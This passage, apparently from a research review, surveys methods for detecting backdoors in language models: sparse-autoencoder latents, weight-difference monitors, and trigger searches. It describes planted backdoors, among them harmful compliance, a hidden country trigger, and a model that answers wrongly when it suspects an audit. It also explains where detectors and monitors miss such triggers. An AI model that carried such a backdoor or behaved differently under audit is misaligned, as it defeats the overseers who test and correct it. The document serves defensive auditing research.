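If an auditor does use such evidence, a reader needs to know how the features were chosen. The two system cards with the most detail answer some of the relevant questions:

| What a reader needs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the SAE or other tool | Layer and snapshot, but not the text | Not given |
| Analysis prompts | Eight sets, with short descriptions | Transcripts flagged as concerning, number not given |
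| Threshold or cap | Ten largest increases published for each of six sets | Passages chosen by an AI investigator |
| Number of latents or passages discarded | Not given | Not given |
| Test on planted behaviour | None reported for this procedure | 12–15% success for the tool, in separate work |

The training data and the analysis prompts, including their number and length, together determine how rare a feature the analysis could have found.

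An auditor should report how many latents were discarded at each stage: how many never fired, how many fired but ranked too low, how many an automated system removed because of their labels, and how many a person read and judged harmless. A single count would not show that only the last group received any real scrutiny. For Sonnet 4.5, the published lists include about 45 labels out of more than a million latents, but a reader can't tell how many more the researchers read.

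Planted behaviour is the only way to measure how often the whole procedure misses something. If auditors find all of $n$ independently planted faults, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate for faults of that kind is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With ten faults, this is 26%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 faults, about four times as many as the behaviours in AuditBench.

The planted faults also need to resemble the faults that auditors claim to rule out. Suppose auditors find all 30 faults that show up in ordinary conversation and none of 30 that depend on a trigger missing from their prompts. An overall success rate of 50% would understate how well they detect the first kind and overstate how well they detect the second, so they should report the two rates separately.

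## Finding unknown triggers by comparing models and reading weights

An auditor who has no text containing the trigger may still have a version of the model from before the backdoor was added, and can compare the two models' weights. The auditor can also read part of what a latent responds to from the weights, without running any text, and can use a search to generate text that activates it. These methods all reduce the dependence on one analysis dataset, though several need the trigger at some other step.

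### Comparing a clean and a backdoored model

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* compares versions of a model with and without a backdoor. The researchers gave both versions the same triggered prompts, passed the activations through the same SAE, and ranked latents by the average difference:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f_i^{\,\text{backdoored}}(x) - f_i^{\,\text{clean}}(x)\big]$$

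The prompts are identical, so any difference must come from the weights. The researchers ran this comparison on Qwen3-8B, with about 65,000 latents, for three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and the third made it refuse everything unless the prompt contained a password. Five latents ranked among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

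The researchers then steered with these five latents in models with four other backdoors. Each figure in the table is the best result from any of the five, so the two figures in a row can come from different latents.

| Backdoor | Reduction in the attack's success when suppressing a latent | Rate of the behaviour on clean prompts when amplifying a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
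| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, from fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, from direct editing of the weights | 42% | 30% |

An auditor needs triggered prompts to find the latents and to test whether suppressing them stops an attack, but not to amplify them. The auditor could therefore plant a few backdoors in a copy of the model, find the latents those backdoors share, amplify them in the model under audit and read its answers. This might expose the behaviour, but not the trigger. The auditor would also have to amplify the same latents in a clean model, because strong enough amplification might make any model give unsafe advice.

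The fine-tuned backdoors also shared a training recipe, so some of the overlap could come from fine-tuning in general. Comparison with a copy fine-tuned on harmless text would show how much of the overlap does.

The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts, using the ten latents that changed most for the harmful-compliance backdoor, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 on Gemma 3 12B. These averages somewhat overstate its performance. The 0.78 for Qwen3-8B includes the backdoor that supplied the training data and omits the weight-edited one, on which the classifier scored 0.52, close to chance. Excluding the first and including the second lowers the average to 0.72. The classifier can recognise a trigger only when given a prompt that contains it, so it is better suited to monitoring a model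 in use than to auditing one beforehand.

The five shared latents failed on a subtler kind of backdoor. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples that paired the year 2027 with content about Israel and earlier years with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel on unrelated questions dated 2027, for example by naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency. The shared latents neither fired strongly nor controlled this behaviour. Two other latents, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, did control it. An auditor who relied on a list of latents from known backdoors would have missed them.

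### Trigger, weights and their interaction

Comparing two models on triggered prompts leaves open whether the latents would also have differed without the trigger. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, settled this by running all four combinations of a clean or poisoned model with a clean or triggered input. For each combination they computed the margin $g$, which is the model's raw score for the attacker's answer minus its score for the original one. The total change is then

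$$g^{PT}-g^{CC} = \underbrace{(g^{CT}-g^{CC})}_{\text{trigger}} + \underbrace{(g^{PC}-g^{CC})}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The first letter stands for the model (clean or poisoned) and the second for the input (clean or triggered). The interaction $I$ is the part of the effect that occurs only when the poisoned weights and the trigger are combined. With a phrase as the trigger, the margin in Gemma 2 9B rose by 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 of this and the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, so the interaction was 18.2, or 97% of the rise. For two other triggers, the interaction's share was 87% and 89%.

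Zeng and colleagues then took the latents whose contribution to the margin changed most and sorted them into four types by their average activation. They repeated this for three models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger. Half of the attacks were dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker gave the poisoned examples a false label, and half were clean-label attacks, in which the attacker added the trigger only to examples that already had the desired label.

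| Type, with activations of one example | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger | Share, dirty-label | Share, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 47% | 21% |
| Silenced by the attack | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 25% | 21% |
| Changed by the weights | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8% | 12% |
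| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 19% | 46% |

(Zeng and colleagues call the second type "suppressed", but they did not test whether other latents hold it below its threshold.)

Only the third type clearly differs between the two models on clean inputs. An auditor who compared the models without triggered prompts would therefore have had a good chance of noticing only about a tenth of these latents. The interaction example would look like a weak, unimportant latent on clean text. An activity filter would keep the silenced example, but it would not look suspicious until someone used the trigger.

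For a defender who does not know the trigger, Zeng and colleagues propose another way to select latents. They compare a small set of clean inputs with the inputs that need protection:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mu_i^{\text{suspicious}} - \mu_i^{\text{clean}}|}{\sigma_i^{\text{clean}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the latent's average activation on each set, $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation on the clean set, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They then set the highest-scoring latents to the values they have in a clean reference model. With the pretrained base model as the reference, attack success rates fell from 61–100% to at most 28%. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, they fell to at most 15%, but anyone who had such a model could use it instead.

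The defender does not have to know the trigger, but it must appear often in the suspicious inputs. The average of the interaction latent in the table rises by 13.7 if all of those inputs contain the trigger, but only by about 0.014 if one in a thousand does, an increase that ordinary variation could easily hide.

### Directions in the weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do without an SAE and look at how fine-tuning changed the weights themselves. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, they subtract the base model's weights and decompose the difference:

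$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

This singular value decomposition splits the change into simple parts, ordered by size $\sigma_k$. Each part responds to one input direction $v_k$ and writes one output direction $u_k$. For each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan keep the output directions of the 20 largest parts for attention and the 20 largest for the MLP, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. While the model is in use, a monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags any input whose similarity falls outside the range so far.

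Across nine setups with planted backdoors, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions the first time, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary exam questions. In one poisoned model, a single direction in layer 4 separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. For comparison, Zhong and Raghunathan looked for the directions along which the activations varied most. These separated the prompts when the data included 313 triggered ones but not when it included ten.

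The rate of false alarms falls as the monitor processes more text. The $n$th ordinary input has about a $2/n$ chance of setting a new high or low along any one direction, so with $t$ directions the rate is at most about $2t/n$. With 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 inputs, but the true rate should be much lower because one unusual input tends to set several records at once. The monitor widens its range after each alarm, so it may not flag the same trigger again.

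The method was less reliable when the fine-tuning had a broader aim. On three models trained to forget a topic, such as Harry Potter or hazardous biology, it detected 36% to 95% of the questions about that topic. Steering along the directions partly restored the hazardous knowledge in one of these models, so at least some of the directions affect behaviour.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* reports much worse results for a direction computed from weight differences, with an AUROC of 0.25 to 0.63. But the researchers took the direction from a model with one backdoor and applied it to models with other backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan compute their directions from the model they are monitoring, which is a large part of their method's appeal.

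A more serious limitation is that the auditor needs a version of the model that predates the backdoor. The Gaperon models learned their triggers during pretraining, so there is no clean base model to subtract. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights directly, detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others.

Their monitor, like the classifier above, recognises a trigger only when somebody uses it. They also used the directions to audit chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and found that developers had emphasised mathematical problem solving, emoji and, unexpectedly, prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They found matching examples in OLMo's fine-tuning data, which is public. These topics were presumably large parts of the fine-tuning. A backdoor from a few hundred documents in a long training run might not change the weights enough to be among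 the top 20 directions.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in image classifiers are provably hard for any efficient algorithm to detect, even with full access to the weights.

### Describing latents without running text

An auditor who does have a dictionary can use its weights to examine latents that never fired. WeightLens, a method that Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, developed for transcoders, describes a latent in three steps:

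1. It compares the latent's encoder direction with the model's embedding of every token and keeps the tokens that match unusually well.
2. It finds earlier latents that strongly promote this one, using the product $d_i \cdot e_j$, and adds the tokens that describe them.
3. It runs each candidate token through the model and keeps those that activate the latent.

The third step runs the model only on single tokens, so it needs no dataset. A latent for a one-word trigger could get an accurate description even if none of the auditor's corpora contained the word.

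WeightLens produced a description for 59% of the latents in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. These descriptions were generally at least as clear as those based on activating text, and the text they described generally activated the latent at least as reliably. But they covered less of what activated each latent. Coverage was lowest in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where most latents depend on context.

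The method would probably miss a trigger of several words. If a latent fires only on the whole phrase "lovely blooming flower", none of the three words activates it alone, so the third step rejects them all. The Gaperon triggers pose a further problem, because attention heads assemble their signal from nine tokens and WeightLens does not trace connections through attention. Golimblevskaia and colleagues' companion method, CircuitLens, does trace them, but it starts from texts that activate the latent.

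Other methods identify a latent by its relatives in neighbouring layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matches the latents of two layers one to one by their weights. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, allow several latents to share a match. They compare a latent's decoder direction $d$ with every decoder direction at an earlier point $P$ in the model and take the best cosine similarity:

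$$s^{(P)} = \max_k\; d \cdot d_k^{(P)}$$

The method looks for close matches to a latent in the previous layer's residual stream and in the current layer's attention and MLP outputs. If only the residual stream has a close match, the latent probably carries over something the model had already represented. If only the attention or MLP output has one, that component probably created the feature. An auditor could use these matches to give a latent that doesn't fire a tentative label, based on a matching latent that does.

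Laptev and colleagues still needed text to validate the links, because they checked whether matched latents fired together on four datasets. Some active latents had no active match, most often in the first six layers, so lacking one is not in itself suspicious. The proportions also differed between datasets in later layers, with Python code and simple children's stories furthest apart.

Similar decoder directions also show only that two latents write similar things, not that one causes the other to fire. In the 8B Gaperon model, the trigger's signal does not resemble French until the very end, so matching by direction would give an auditor little reason to connect a trigger latent with the French ones. The product $d_i \cdot e_j$, which WeightLens uses, is better suited to finding such causal links.

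All of these methods use a dictionary trained on text, so they cannot describe a feature the dictionary lacks. The Gaperon SAEs trained without triggers still had good detectors for them, but other SAEs can't be relied on to do the same. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore go too far when they write that an SAE has no backdoor feature "by definition" unless its training data includes a sizable fraction of backdoor activations.

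The latents also vary between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that, in the small model Pythia-160M, latents from different runs matched less closely as the dictionary grew and more closely after longer training. An auditor can train a second dictionary and look for latents that appear in both, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* points out that two matching methods can pair the same latents even when their directions are only moderately similar.

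### Generating text for a silent latent

Generating text that activates a latent avoids these shortcuts, because a person can read and test the result. Graham and colleagues' best method on the 205 latents in ContextBench was a variant of the gradient search. Every 15 steps, it freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation and some random others, then has a second language model rewrite the rest to make the text more natural. Its texts activated 97% of the latents more strongly than the best examples from a training corpus.

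For almost every latent, the search produced text that activated it more strongly than text GPT-4o wrote using the latent's published label and example texts. The search also corrected some labels. In one case, the label misled GPT-4o, and the search showed that the latent mostly fired on the number "1".

These latents were not silent, however, because Graham and colleagues excluded any that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. Finding text that activates a silent latent is harder. Below the latent's threshold, its activation stays zero after any small change to the text, so the gradient gives the search no direction. One remedy is to maximise the input before the threshold, $e_i \cdot x + b_i$, which can rise long before the latent fires.

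The search's success on backdoors depended on its target. When the target was to increase the probability of the unwanted behaviour, the search found a one-word password in 5% of attempts and never found a password of two or three words. Graham and colleagues explain that the model's behaviour shows no sign of progress until the whole phrase is present. The search also failed on a model that answered wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an audit. When they then trained a classifier on examples of that trigger and used its direction as the target, the resulting texts made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases.

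An auditor does not have those examples, but a trigger latent could serve the same purpose if its input rises with each correct word. The auditor would have to find that latent among millions. Zhong and Raghunathan's directions might be a better place to start, since a 32-layer model has only 1,280 of them and they come from the suspect change. This combination would need neither the trigger nor a dictionary, and would be easy to test on models with known backdoors.

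### SAEs as tools for discovery

Peng and colleagues argue for SAEs as discovery tools with two main examples. In the first, researchers trained an SAE on representations of news headlines, picked the latents that predicted clicks and had a language model label them. The resulting hypotheses about what attracts clicks held up better than those from topic models or from asking a language model directly. In the second, a language model was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the second line, so it seemed to have planned the rhyme in advance.

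In both cases, the researchers did not know the concept but had text in which it mattered. The headlines came with click rates, and the couplet produced the rhyme. A hidden trigger is unknown in a stronger sense, because the auditor has neither the concept nor any text that contains it. The comparisons of clean and backdoored models fit the argument well if "unknown" is meant in the weaker sense. Using triggered prompts, researchers narrowed the SAE's 65,000 latents to five that affected several backdoors. Without those prompts, there would have been much less evidence for choosing among the latents.

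Peng and colleagues add that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery than in detection, since a researcher can check each candidate afterwards, for example by testing whether headlines with the proposed concept get more clicks. These checks protect against false leads, but they can't recover a latent that was never listed as a candidate. A study of headlines that misses a concept has one fewer hypothesis, whereas an auditor could miss the backdoor.

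Other methods can also discover the unexpected. Weight differences revealed a model's focus on Midjourney prompts, and the agents in AuditBench did better by reading many sampled answers than by reading SAE latents. SAEs have a clearer advantage after another method has found a suspicious prompt or answer, because they can suggest what the model was representing at that point, as they did in the reward-model game.
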